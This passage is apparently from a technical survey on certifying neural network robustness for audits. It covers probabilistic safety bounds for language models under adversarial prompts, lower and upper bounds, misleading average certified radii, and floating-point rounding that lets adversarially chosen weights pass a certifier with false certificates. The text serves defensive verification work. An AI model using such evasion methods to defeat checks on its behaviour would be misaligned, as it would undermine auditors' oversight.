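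In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for responses that break the constraint, then add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a proven lower bound on the probability of a violation. Patterns in the model's internal activity guide the search. If they guide it poorly, the search misses more violations, but the bound remains valid. In one test, sampling found no violations and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.2%. With the same number of generated tokens, the search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. This lower bound shows that violations are possible, but showing that they are rare would require an upper bound.

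Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, prove both a lower and an upper bound. Their program repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response and checks each finished one. Suppose it has found compliant responses with a total probability of 0.60 and violating ones with a total of 0.25. The remaining 0.15 belongs to unfinished responses that may or may not comply, so the probability of compliance is between 0.60 and 0.75. If the audit requires 0.9, the program can already certify the prompt as risky. It certifies a prompt as safe once the lower bound reaches 0.9, and leaves it undecided if 0.9 lies between the bounds.

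On 300 prompts designed to draw toxic text from Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 279 as risky and 1 as safe, and left 20 undecided. A verifier that added up the probabilities of randomly sampled responses certified 34 as risky and none as safe, although it ran the model more than four times as often. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt, but the responses were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation grows quickly with length. The bounds also depend on the automatic test for toxicity.

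When an adversary picks the prompt, a "risky" result is much stronger than a "safe" one. A single risky prompt proves that an attack exists, while a safe result covers only that exact prompt and may fail if one word changes. The adversary can also repeat a safe prompt. If 10% of responses to it violate the constraint, which the threshold of 0.9 allows, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one violation.

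Wadhwa and colleagues also bound the share of risky prompts in a collection of adversarial ones. In their privacy test, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for each of five models. But an adversary doesn't draw prompts at random and needs only one that works.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a bound that holds for every possible prompt. They pair the main model with a small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted topic, that never sees the prompt. The system releases a response of N tokens only if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where k sets how strict the test is. After T rejected attempts, it declines to answer. For any prompt, the probability that the system gives a particular response y is therefore at most

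T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

where G(y) is the guide's probability for y. Since the prompt does not appear in this expression, an adversary cannot raise the bound by rewording it.

On medical questions, when k was set so that no off-topic response in the test set could have a probability above 10⁻⁵, the system rejected 15% of good answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

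The limit applies to each response separately. There may be millions of ways to phrase the same forbidden answer, and if a million responses each have a limit of 10⁻⁵, their combined limit is 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute a useful bound for the whole set of forbidden responses, so an adversary who would accept any of them may still have a good chance of getting one.

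## Which audit decisions a lower bound can settle

An auditor usually starts from a requirement, such as an exact radius of at least 0.5 at a given input. If τ is the required value, a certified radius and an attack lead to one of three results:

- The model passes if its certified radius is at least τ.
- The model fails if an attack finds a different label at a distance below τ.
- Otherwise the case is undecided, and the auditor can tighten the bound or run a stronger attack.

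A pass and a fail are both proven results, however wide the bracket is. If τ is 0.5, a bracket from 0.6 to 6 settles the case, but a bracket from 0.49 to 0.51 does not, because it contains τ.

Undecided cases are most common when the exact radius is close to τ. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes test cases that are robust by construction, each at a chosen gap from a known point on the decision boundary. Cases with smaller gaps are harder for α,β-CROWN to certify. Stricter requirements also make certification harder. The verifier in *FocusBranch* (2026), which handles attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, verified 99.8% of test cases when three pixels could change, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five.

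### Brackets on verified robust accuracy

Many requirements concern a share of inputs, for example that a model must be both correct and robust on at least 60% of test images. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at a stated radius. It is a lower bound on the share that is actually correct and robust, because some robust inputs may lack a certificate. Attacks give an upper bound, since if they succeed on a share E of the inputs, at most 1 − E can be robust, as Maleki and colleagues note.

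Fromherz and colleagues published both bounds for eight networks, using 100 test images and two minutes per image. They got the lower bound from their projection search and the upper bound by attacking the correctly classified images that none of their three verifiers had settled. The radius is 0.25 in the Euclidean norm, or 0.1 for the colour photographs. The last column uses a requirement of 0.6.

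| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers of 20 units | 0.82 | 0.84 | pass |
| Digits, 6 layers of 20 | 0.74 | 0.85 | pass |
| Digits, 9 layers of 20 | 0.42 | 0.82 | undecided |
| Digits, 3 layers of 40 | 0.51 | 0.89 | undecided |
| Clothing, 4 layers of 200 | 0.73 | 0.76 | pass |
| Clothing, 6 layers of 200 | 0.60 | 0.75 | pass |
| Clothing, 20 layers of 100 | 0.61 | 0.66 | pass |
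| Colour photographs, convolutional | 0.27 | 0.27 | fail |

The last network misclassifies most of its images, so it could not reach 0.6 even if it were robust on all of them.

For the nine-layer digit network, 40 images are unsettled. The network passes if a verifier certifies 18 of them and fails if attacks succeed on 23. The projection search ran out of time on 37 of the 40, and no attack succeeded on any of them, so more verification time looks more useful than more attacks.

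These results depend on the verifier. If the auditor had used only GeoCert, with the same time limit, one network would have passed instead of the five that passed with the projection search. With only the mixed-integer program, none would have passed. The networks that no longer passed would have been undecided rather than failed, because the upper bounds would be the same.

An auditor can also combine certificates from several verifiers. In the harder test by Maleki and colleagues, one verifier certified 14% of the images, another certified 22%, and together they certified 36%. The upper bound was 48%. A 30% requirement is therefore undecided with either verifier alone, but the network passes with both. A 40% requirement stays undecided even with both, and the network fails a 50% requirement.

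### Sampling error is not slack

The brackets in the table apply to only 100 images. If the requirement concerns all the images the network will process, the auditor must also allow for sampling error. The auditor can do this by replacing the lower bound with its lower confidence limit and the upper bound with its upper confidence limit. If each limit has 97.5% confidence, the wider bracket contains the true value with at least 95% confidence.

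The first digit network still passes, although its bracket widens from 0.82–0.84 to about 0.73–0.91. The two clothing networks with lower bounds of 0.60 and 0.61 no longer pass, because their lower confidence limits are 0.50 and 0.51. The count changes from five passes, two undecided and one fail to three passes, four undecided and one fail. Even the wider brackets assume a random sample, and Fromherz and colleagues describe their images only as "arbitrary".

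More images reduce the sampling error, and more verification time reduces the slack, but neither can replace the other. A million more images would still leave the nine-layer digit network with a bracket of roughly 0.42 to 0.82 if the verifier kept the same time limit. For the 20-layer clothing network, the problem is sampling error. If its certified share stayed at 0.61, about 9,100 images would raise the lower confidence limit to 0.60. Testing that many is practical because the projection search took a median of 0.057 seconds per image on this network.

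### What slack costs the audited party

If a method typically certifies a fraction r of the exact radius, a model needs an exact radius of τ/r, or 1/r times the required radius, to get a certificate of τ.

If a lower bound is 0.83 of the exact radius, the ratio that Jordan and colleagues' results give for a small network, the exact radius must be about 1.2 times the requirement for the bound to meet it. With their ratio of 0.71 for the maximum norm, the factor is 1.4. For the widest clothing network that Fromherz and colleagues tested, Fast-Lin's median bound was 0.035 of the projection search's bound, so the factor is about 29. To meet a requirement of 0.5, the model would need an exact radius of more than 14, or even more if the projection bound is itself loose. Half the images had an even lower ratio.

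A developer is unlikely to make a network 29 times as robust. It would be easier to use a tighter verifier, or to retrain the network to be easier to certify, which might reduce its accuracy.

A certificate of τ/2 proves only that the exact radius is at least τ/2, even if the method typically certifies half the exact radius. A regulator who accepted such certificates would pass many good models that would otherwise fail, but would also pass a model with an exact radius of 0.6τ if its bound were unusually tight.

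r is also hard to know for a particular model, because calculating it requires the exact radius and a bracket gives only a limit. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) certifies smoothed models that predict a number instead of a class. In one test, the model estimated the angle of a rotated digit, and the certificate covered changes to the image that move the estimate by at most 10 degrees. The radius at which an attack moved the estimate by more than 10 degrees was on average 3.41 times the certified radius.

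For an image with a certified radius of 0.15 and an attack radius of 0.51, the exact radius could be anywhere between the two, so we can't conclude that it is 3.41 times the certified one. If the exact radius is 0.17, the certificate is nearly tight and the attack is poor, while if it is 0.50, almost all of the gap is there because the certified radius is too low.

The average also leaves out 18 of the 100 images, on which the attack did not succeed within its search limit of 5. The average certified radius for the other 82 was 0.146, so the excluded images probably had ratios above 30. For two of the 82 images, the ratio was below 1, so the attack succeeded inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error in the certificates, which have only 95% confidence. An upper bound can therefore also be used to check a lower bound, since at least one of them must be wrong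 if the upper bound is smaller.

### Wrongful rejection and wrongful approval

An auditor who has no time to settle an undecided case must still approve or reject the model. Inspectors of manufactured goods have the same problem when a measurement is too uncertain to show whether, say, a metal block has the right length. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes a guide to such decisions, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), the edition from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes the consumer's risk, that the inspector accepts a bad item, from the producer's risk, that the inspector rejects a good one. Inspectors can set their acceptance limits to balance the two.

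If an auditor approves only models with a certificate, and the proofs are valid, the consumer's risk (approving a model that fails the standard) is zero. The producer's risk (rejecting a model that meets it) depends on the slack, the gap between the lower bound and the exact value. If the auditor instead approves every model that survives an attack, the producer's risk is zero and the consumer's risk depends on how good the attack is.

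Whether to approve or reject an undecided model depends on the probability p that it meets the requirement. The expected loss from rejecting it is p times the loss from a wrongful rejection, and the expected loss from approving it is (1 − p) times the loss from a wrongful approval. If a wrongful approval causes ten times the loss of a wrongful rejection, the auditor should reject unless p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

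The maximum-norm experiments of Fromherz and colleagues give some idea of p for single inputs. Their projection search left 45 of 600 cases undecided across six networks, and a complete verifier settled all 600. Comparing the totals shows that 24 of the 45 were robust and 21 were not. The robust share ranged from one in six on the smallest digit network to six in eight on one of the clothing networks. On these figures, an auditor who treats an undecided result as a fail will be wrong about half the time.

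Guessing was unnecessary in that experiment because the complete verifier's median time was about two seconds or less on every network. Where a complete verifier would take days, the consequences of the two errors matter more. Rejecting a fair lending model could leave the bank using an older, less fair one, so rejection is not always the cautious choice.

### Why bounds cannot rank models

Suppose model A has an exact radius of 1.0 and a certified radius of 0.3, while model B has an exact radius of 0.5 and a certified radius of 0.45. Ranking by certified radius puts B first, although A is twice as robust. Both certificates are sound, but A's is further below its exact radius.

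Bounds prove that one model is more robust than another only when the first model's lower bound exceeds the second's upper bound. If the certified lower bounds are 0.3 for model A and 0.45 for model B, and attacks give upper bounds of 1.1 for A and 0.6 for B, the ranges overlap and the order is unknown. Raising A's lower bound above 0.6 would prove that A is more robust, with no further work on B.

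In the table of eight networks, the digit network with three layers of 20 units has a lower bound of 0.82, and the one with three layers of 40 has 0.51. The second could still be more robust, because its upper bound of 0.89 is higher than the first network's 0.84. The clothing network with bounds of 0.73–0.76 is proven more robust, on the images tested, than the one with bounds of 0.61–0.66.

This weakens the test in which Yadav and colleagues compared networks trained with and without weight decay. They had only lower bounds, so the network with the smaller certificates may just have more slack. Weight decay could plausibly reduce both slack and sensitivity. Croce and colleagues' training penalty probably did so on images of clothing.

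Upper bounds would have made the comparison much stronger. For each person, Yadav and colleagues could have searched for a similar person of the same sex who gets a different decision from the network without weight decay. If the distance between the two people is smaller than the certified radius of the network with weight decay, that network has the larger exact radius for the first person. The search only requires running the model enough times, without a proof system.

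Even a proven ranking of models by radius may not match their ranking by fairness. According to *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), training a model to treat groups more equally can reduce the average distance from people's data to the decision boundary. A model with smaller radii than another may therefore have a smaller accuracy gap between groups.

### Comparing groups

Slack can also differ between groups within one model. Suppose men and women both have an exact radius of 1.0, but the method certifies 80% of it for men and 40% for women. The certified radii are then 0.8 and 0.4, so the model appears less robust for women's applications even though it is equally robust for both groups. If the exact radii are instead 0.5 for men and 1.0 for women, the same percentages give both groups a certified radius of 0.4, which hides a real disparity.

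With lower and upper bounds on each group's average radius, the auditor can bound the difference between the groups. If the average radius is between 0.8 and 1.2 for one group and between 0.4 and 0.7 for the other, the gap is at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and at most 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. This proves a disparity but only loosely constrains its size.

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call a model biased in robustness if one group is much closer to the decision boundary than the rest. For each group, they measured the share of correctly classified images that lie farther than a given distance from the boundary, then combined the results for all distances into one score. They used two attacks to get upper bounds on an image's distance to the boundary and randomized smoothing to get lower bounds.

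To check these methods, they used multinomial logistic regression, a linear model simple enough that they could compute the exact distances. They divided the images in five datasets by class and, where possible, by gender or ethnicity, which gave 151 groups. Each attack agreed with the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the others in 125 cases, or 83%. Randomized smoothing agreed in 101 cases, or 67%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so its certified radii contained some information, but they were wrong for a third of the groups.

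Not all of those errors come from slack, because smoothing certifies a modified model. A smoothed model's certified radius and an attack on the original model therefore do not give lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. Nanda and colleagues warn against giving much weight to comparisons between smoothing and attacks. An auditor who wants to prove a disparity needs both bounds for the same model.

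On five convolutional networks, the two attacks agreed on the direction of the disparity in 708 of 755 comparisons. Both could still be wrong, because they give upper bounds and could overestimate the same groups. In a dataset of faces, images labelled "black" were less robust than the others on all the models, whether estimated with the attacks or with smoothing. That agreement across methods is better evidence of a real disparity, but it does not prove one.

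The more recent *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculates disparity from lower bounds alone. It averages a certified score for each class of images and subtracts the lowest average from the highest. In tests on 22 networks, "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the 17 trained on CIFAR-10. But the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the real difference. If two classes have certified averages of 0.5 and 0.3, the certified difference is 0.2, but the exact averages could both be 0.6, with no difference, or they could be 0.5 and 1.0, with a difference of 0.5.

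Shah and colleagues also propose that a model should pass only if its lowest class average reaches a required τ. This is a valid use of lower bounds, because every class's exact average is then at least τ. However, the way they calculate the scores raises doubt about whether the scores are lower bounds. Each score is 1.25 times the difference between the model's confidence in the correct class and in the next most likely class. The confidence depends on a "temperature" setting that does not affect the model's decisions, and Shah and colleagues choose the setting that makes the scores of different models best match the order of their accuracies. At a low enough temperature, almost every correctly classified image gets a score near 1.25, even if its exact radius is 0.1. Proving that the scores are lower bounds at a given temperature would require a further assumption about how quickly the confidence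 can change.

### Average certified radius

Research on certified robustness often averages lower bounds over a whole dataset. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) describes this practice as "widely-adopted" and uses averages over 100 images to compare verifiers. An average can be reasonable for comparing verifiers, because the networks and images stay the same and only the bound changes, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether a model is good enough.

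Suppose one model has a certified radius of 10 for one applicant and 0 for nine others, while a second has 0.9 for all ten. If the requirement is a radius of 0.5, the second model meets it for all ten applicants and the first for only one, even though the first has the higher average radius (1.0 versus 0.9).

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that the problem is especially severe for smoothed models. They compare two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes. The first ignores its input and always returns the same class, so it is right half the time and its answers never change under noise. The second is right on every input with probability 0.9 under noise. With a noise level of 1 and an error probability of 0.001 per certificate, the averages are as follows, counting misclassified inputs as zero:

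| Samples per input | Classifier that ignores its input | Classifier with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order of the two classifiers changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. Beyond 200 samples, the useless classifier stays ahead. Its average grows without limit as the number of samples increases, while the other's average cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28.

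This happens because the radius rises steeply as the probability approaches 1. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about 0.76σ to its radius, as much as raising it from 0.5 to about 0.78 on a difficult input. An input that stays below 0.5 adds nothing to the average. A developer can therefore improve the average by concentrating on easy inputs.

Sun and colleagues found that the leading training methods do this in practice. The resulting networks did worse on difficult images than networks trained with plain Gaussian noise. They also built a training method that discards difficult images and gives easy ones more weight, and it achieved the highest average yet reported on CIFAR-10. They give the example of a face recognition model that scores well but never learns to recognise certain people, a failure that a fairness audit should detect.

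They suggest reporting the distribution of the probabilities under noise instead. For an audit with a fixed requirement, the share of inputs certified at τ, reported separately for each group, is more direct. The full distribution of certified radii is even more useful because readers can apply their own requirement.

### What a report should state

A reader can apply the decision rule to a published result only if the report gives enough detail. It should include:

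- the lower bound, with the norm and, for a share of inputs, the radius and the number of inputs tested;
- the upper bound and the attack that produced it;
- the verification method, including whether it certifies the original model or a smoothed one;
- the time limit per input and the hardware;
- the share of inputs left undecided, separately for each group if the audit compares groups.

For the nine-layer digit network, the central result would read: "Between 42% and 82% of 100 test images are correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 0.25. The projection search had two minutes per image and left 40% undecided." A reader given only the lower bound might think the network is fragile. Naming the method matters just as much, because GeoCert's lower bound for the same network was 10% and the mixed-integer program's was zero.

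Certification rates are hard to compare when their time limits aren't given, because the limits vary so much. *FocusBranch* used a limit of 30 minutes per case for most networks and an hour for the largest, while an earlier study of the same kind of attack used five hours. A verifier that certifies 88% of cases with a 30-minute limit may be better than one that certifies 95% with a five-hour limit, but a reader who sees only the percentages would think the second is better.

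## Whether the proof covers the network as it runs

Most certification proofs apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers. A computer can't store most real numbers exactly, so a deployed network rounds after nearly every operation. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 therefore gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. The order of operations can vary with the software and the hardware.

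If rounding changes the label of an input inside the certified radius, the certificate is false, even though the proof about real numbers is correct.

In the annual verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so they also scored the tools with a tolerance of one millionth. Ladner and colleagues point out that, with a tolerance, one tool could prove a property while another disproved a slightly looser version of it, and the judges might have to accept both answers. Since 2026 the organisers have rerun every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and a counterexample that works only within the tolerance can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

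Running the network can confirm a counterexample, but it can't confirm a proof of safety. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes a test in which researchers translated the competition's networks into C and checked each counterexample on the translated network, but had to assume that the proofs of safety were correct.

### The hope that slack absorbs the rounding

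Rounding errors are usually tiny and certified radii are usually conservative, so the gap between the certified radius and the true one might cover the errors. Earlier researchers had already used rounding to make complete verifiers give wrong answers, but those verifiers leave no such gap. Murray tested whether the gap covers the errors in the Lipschitz check, where it is large.

A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on the margin's sensitivity. The check certifies an input x at radius ε if the margin m(x) satisfies

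m(x) > L · ε

With more than two classes, the check runs once for each rival class. To find L, the certifier multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. ReLUs never increase the distance between two points, so they can be left out of the product. If two hidden layers have norms 2 and 3, and the final weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1.5, then L = 9, and a margin of 3.6 certifies every radius below 0.4. L is usually too large, because the layers rarely all stretch the same change as much as they can.

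Suppose this network passes the check at radius 0.3, where L · ε is 2.7, but the real margin falls by at most 1 within that radius. The real margin is then at least 2.6 everywhere in the ball. The certificate can be false only if the rounding errors at the input and at some nearby point add up to at least 2.6, and in ordinary networks they are far smaller.

### False certificates

Murray tested the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). The certifier computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. The three networks ran in float32 and classified handwritten digits, clothing and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

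Murray first searched close to the decision boundary for false certificates of any radius, and stopped after finding 30 for each network. Their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in an audit. In float16, a coarser 16-bit format, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

Murray then took the test images certified at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 and searched around each one for an image with a different label. The search found none on the three ordinarily trained networks. This result is believable because the rounding errors are tiny, but a failed search does not prove that no such image exists.

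When an adversary had chosen the weights, however, the search refuted the certificates of 24 digit images (0.25% of those certified), 204 clothing images (2.5%) and 370 photographs (7.9%). These are minimums, since the search could have missed some. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have raised suspicion, because the digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points.

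Slack gives no guarantee against rounding errors because it depends on the network's behaviour in real arithmetic. In real arithmetic, the adversary's digit network had the same Lipschitz constants as the original and nearly the same margins, but its rounding errors were about a million times as large. The check does not account for rounding, so it could not distinguish the two networks.

A larger L would not solve the problem. Rounding to two decimal places turns 0.00499 into 0.00 and 0.00501 into 0.01. Inputs just below and just above 0.005 give outputs that differ by 0.01 however close the inputs are, so no finite L can bound the change per unit of distance.

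Other checks can have the same problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound in theory but unsound for the deployed network.

### Bounding the rounding separately

Murray's repaired method keeps L for the real-number network and adds two limits on the rounding error. It certifies an input if

computed margin > L · ε + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ limits the error in the margin at the input itself and E₂ limits it at every other input in the ball. Subtracting E₁ from the computed margin gives a safe value for the real margin at the input. Subtracting L · ε gives a safe value for the real margin anywhere in the ball, and subtracting E₂ gives one for the margin that the computer would produce there. If the result is positive, the label can't change. In the example above, the certificate survives if E₁ and E₂ add up to less than 0.9.

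The method finds these limits layer by layer. Each layer magnifies incoming error by at most roughly its spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. A float32 operation is off by at most one part in about 17 million, so adding up 3,072 products, as the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network does, can produce an error of about 0.02% of their total size. In float16 the same calculation gives a useless limit of 150%, and the method certified no inputs in that format. The method also has to prove that no number grows too large for the format, because the error limits don't hold after an overflow.

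Before the model is in use, its developer can run it in float64, a more precise 64-bit format, and measure some quantities that the method would otherwise replace with worst-case bounds. The table gives the share of test inputs certified in float32.

| Test data | Ignoring rounding | With worst-case rounding limits | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
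| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 27 points, while the 62-class character network, which has the same hidden layers, loses about one. The rounding limits grow with the length of the input vector, and the allowance L · ε grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 200 times as long as the radius, compared with about 35 times for the characters.

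Most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates are probably true, since Murray found no false certificates at that radius on the ordinarily trained network. The rounding limits are themselves loose, so an auditor should treat these inputs as undecided.

The repaired method rejected every false certificate Murray had found. It certified nothing on the adversary's networks, so on the digits it lost 9,549 certificates, of which only 24 were known to be false. This is reasonable for a network whose arithmetic is so unreliable.

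ERAN, the only other public tool of this kind that Murray knew of for networks this size, lost much more. On the digits, it kept 99.6% of the verified robust accuracy it had when rounding was ignored, but on the other four image networks it kept between 1.3% and 70%, even in a configuration that undercounted the rounding. With the float64 measurements, Murray's method kept 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3% on the others. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates by accounting for rounding.

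### A certifier with a proof of its own

The certifier is also a program and can contain errors. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier certifier that Leino and two co-authors had released with a training method in 2021. It could understate the sensitivity of networks with small weights, it certified any output in which all classes had equal scores, and its rounding could reduce a Lipschitz constant to zero. For one digit-recognition network, it reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 certified images out of a test set of 10,000.

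Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer specifies what the code must achieve, and Dafny checks that it does so for every possible input. They specified that the certifier must be sound.

The program certified 95.74% of the digit images, only 0.02 points fewer than the earlier certifier, and attacks showed that at most 97.46% were robust. But calculating with exact fractions is slow, and computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray later cut the 19 hours to about 20 seconds by using float64 and keeping track of the rounding error.

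A user of the verified certifier must still trust that Dafny and its compiler work correctly, and that a few standard facts about matrices, which Tobler and colleagues assume without proof, are true. These risks are small. A larger risk is that the proof describes a network in real arithmetic, while the network runs in floating point. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Murray exploits it to produce false certificates. The certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

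Murray's method covers the network's rounding, and a proof checker has verified its theorems, but not the 2,000 lines of Python that apply them. So neither certifier has both a proof that covers the network's rounding and a proof of its own code. Murray's theorems also assume that the computer follows the standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, breaks these rules in float32 by replacing extremely small numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to this case, though without a machine-checked proof. The theory still doesn't cover special operations on AI chips.

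### When an auditor can ignore rounding

An auditor can reasonably ignore rounding error if the weights come from ordinary training by someone with no motive to manipulate them, the network runs in float32 or float64, and the required radius is far larger than the scale of that error. In Murray's tests, the smallest standard radius was about 70,000 times the largest radius at which the search found a false certificate for an ordinary float32 network.

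An auditor should ask for a proof that includes rounding when the audited company supplies the weights and benefits from the certificate, as a bank does in a fairness audit. High accuracy doesn't remove the need for one, as the adversary's digit network shows. The auditor should also ask for one if the network runs in a coarse format such as float16, where the rounding error in each operation can be 8,192 times as large as in float32. Murray's method can't yet provide a useful proof in float16, so the company may have to run the model in float32.

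An auditor with access to the model can run the same inputs in float32 and float64 and compare the margins. A large difference would probably expose a network like the adversary's, but a small one doesn't rule out large differences on inputs the auditor didn't test.

### Fixed-point arithmetic in zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge systems usually replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, whole numbers stored with an agreed scale. At a scale of 1,000, the system stores 0.3147 as 315. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, and the proof specifies every rounding step, so the result doesn't depend on the hardware. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to verify deployed networks soundly, because its rounding error can be bounded.

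This helps only if the bank makes its decisions with the fixed-point network. If it uses the floating-point original, the certificate is about a different network. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) makes this distinction for language models. The proof covers the converted model, and the difference between its outputs and the original's is a separate quantity, the fidelity error. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of precision in existing systems to fixed-point numbers.

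The auditor can't assume that the two versions are equally robust, or that using more bits always makes a network more robust. *QVIP* (2022) cites earlier work showing that a network can gain or lose robustness at an input as the number of bits increases. Fixed-point networks need their own verifiers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) describes exact methods that model every bit of the calculation, but they work only on fairly small networks.

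The certificate's calculation also has to round in the safe direction, because rounding the sensitivity down can make the certified radius too large. A zero-knowledge proof would still be valid in that case, since it shows only that the bank did the calculation as specified, including the rounding.

PANDA has this weakness, since Zhong and colleagues have not proved that its certificates are sound after rounding, even for the fixed-point network. Their evidence is experimental. With 14 bits, the average difference between PANDA's bounds and those of ordinary CROWN was at most 6.33% for every network tested. With 8 bits, the difference was 12.60% in the single test on FairProof's Adult network. PANDA also certified every input it was run on, but CROWN had already certified all of them, so the experiment could not have revealed a case where rounding led PANDA to certify an input that CROWN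 would not. Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting Azkaban's approach, which replaces each number with an interval wide enough to allow for the rounding error.

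## Whether the certified quantity is the one the audit needs

A bound can be tight, with a proof that accounts for every rounding error, and still not measure what the auditor needs to know. Suppose a bank's model rejects every loan application. No change to an applicant's data alters the decision, so the exact radius is unlimited and local individual fairness is perfect. Group disparity is also zero, since both groups have an approval rate of zero.

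Zhang and colleagues note that only a trivial model, such as one that always gives the same answer, can be fair on every possible input. One of their own networks comes close to this. Of the three networks they trained on Compas, the reoffending data, the third had no measured disparity and the lowest bound, but it answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 52.24% of the time, compared with 66.59% for the first. An auditor choosing by the lowest bound would have picked a network that had learned almost nothing.

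### Stable answers and correct answers

Verified robust accuracy partly solves this problem, because it counts only correct answers. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 10%.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model's accuracy under any attack within the certified radius is at least its verified robust accuracy, apart from sampling error in the test set. The proof assumes that the true label doesn't change within that radius.

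This works only where the auditor knows the right answers. Nobody knows when someone applies for a loan whether they would repay it, and a fairness certificate for one applicant does not require the prediction to be accurate.

A certificate can still be evidence that an answer is right, though not proof. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz et al., 2024) reports tests of networks that recognise traffic signs. In its summary example, about 90% of answers were right and 8% wrong. Keeping only answers certified at a small radius left 80% of the images with a right answer and 2% with a wrong one, so the share of wrong answers among those kept fell from about 8% to 2.4%.

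This evidence weakened when the images changed. On ordinary test images, a randomly chosen right answer had a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the network. When Franco and colleagues shrank the images by random amounts, this fell to between 50% and 54%, which is about chance. Accuracy had fallen to between 25% and 39%, so the radius no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones when most answers were wrong.

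### Inputs unlike the training data

For ReLU networks, certificates can even grow as inputs become more unusual. Franco and colleagues prove that an input multiplied by ever larger numbers is eventually certified, under mild conditions on the weights and provided that the ball around the input fits inside one activation region. A ReLU network has finitely many regions, so an input moving outward in a straight line eventually enters one and stays there. The score is linear in that region, so the winning class's lead keeps growing while its sensitivity to changes in the input stays the same.

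The two-input network used earlier to illustrate projection distances behaves this way. Its exact radius is 0.8 at the origin, about 8.5 at (10, 0) and about 848 at (1000, 0). If the training data all lay within a few units of the origin, they would provide no evidence about (1000, 0), yet that point would have by far the largest certificate.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme inputs are unlikely for images, because pixel values have fixed limits. Income and debt have no such limits, so a typing error that adds three zeros to an applicant's income could produce a very large certified radius.

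Their experiments used images within the normal limits. They showed photographs of animals and vehicles to a network trained on traffic signs. Its training data had also included unrelated images, which developers sometimes add to lower a network's confidence on such images. A traffic sign had a larger certified radius than an unrelated photograph only 19% of the time. Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar images ranked the two correctly at least 97% of the time.

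The result was less extreme for other networks. With three other kinds of training, the traffic sign had the larger radius 55% to 72% of the time, and for networks trained on handwritten digits the figure was 78% to 94%. Unfamiliar inputs don't always get larger certified radii, but the radii are an unreliable way to detect them. Franco and colleagues recommend also using a separate detector.

### Who counts as a similar person

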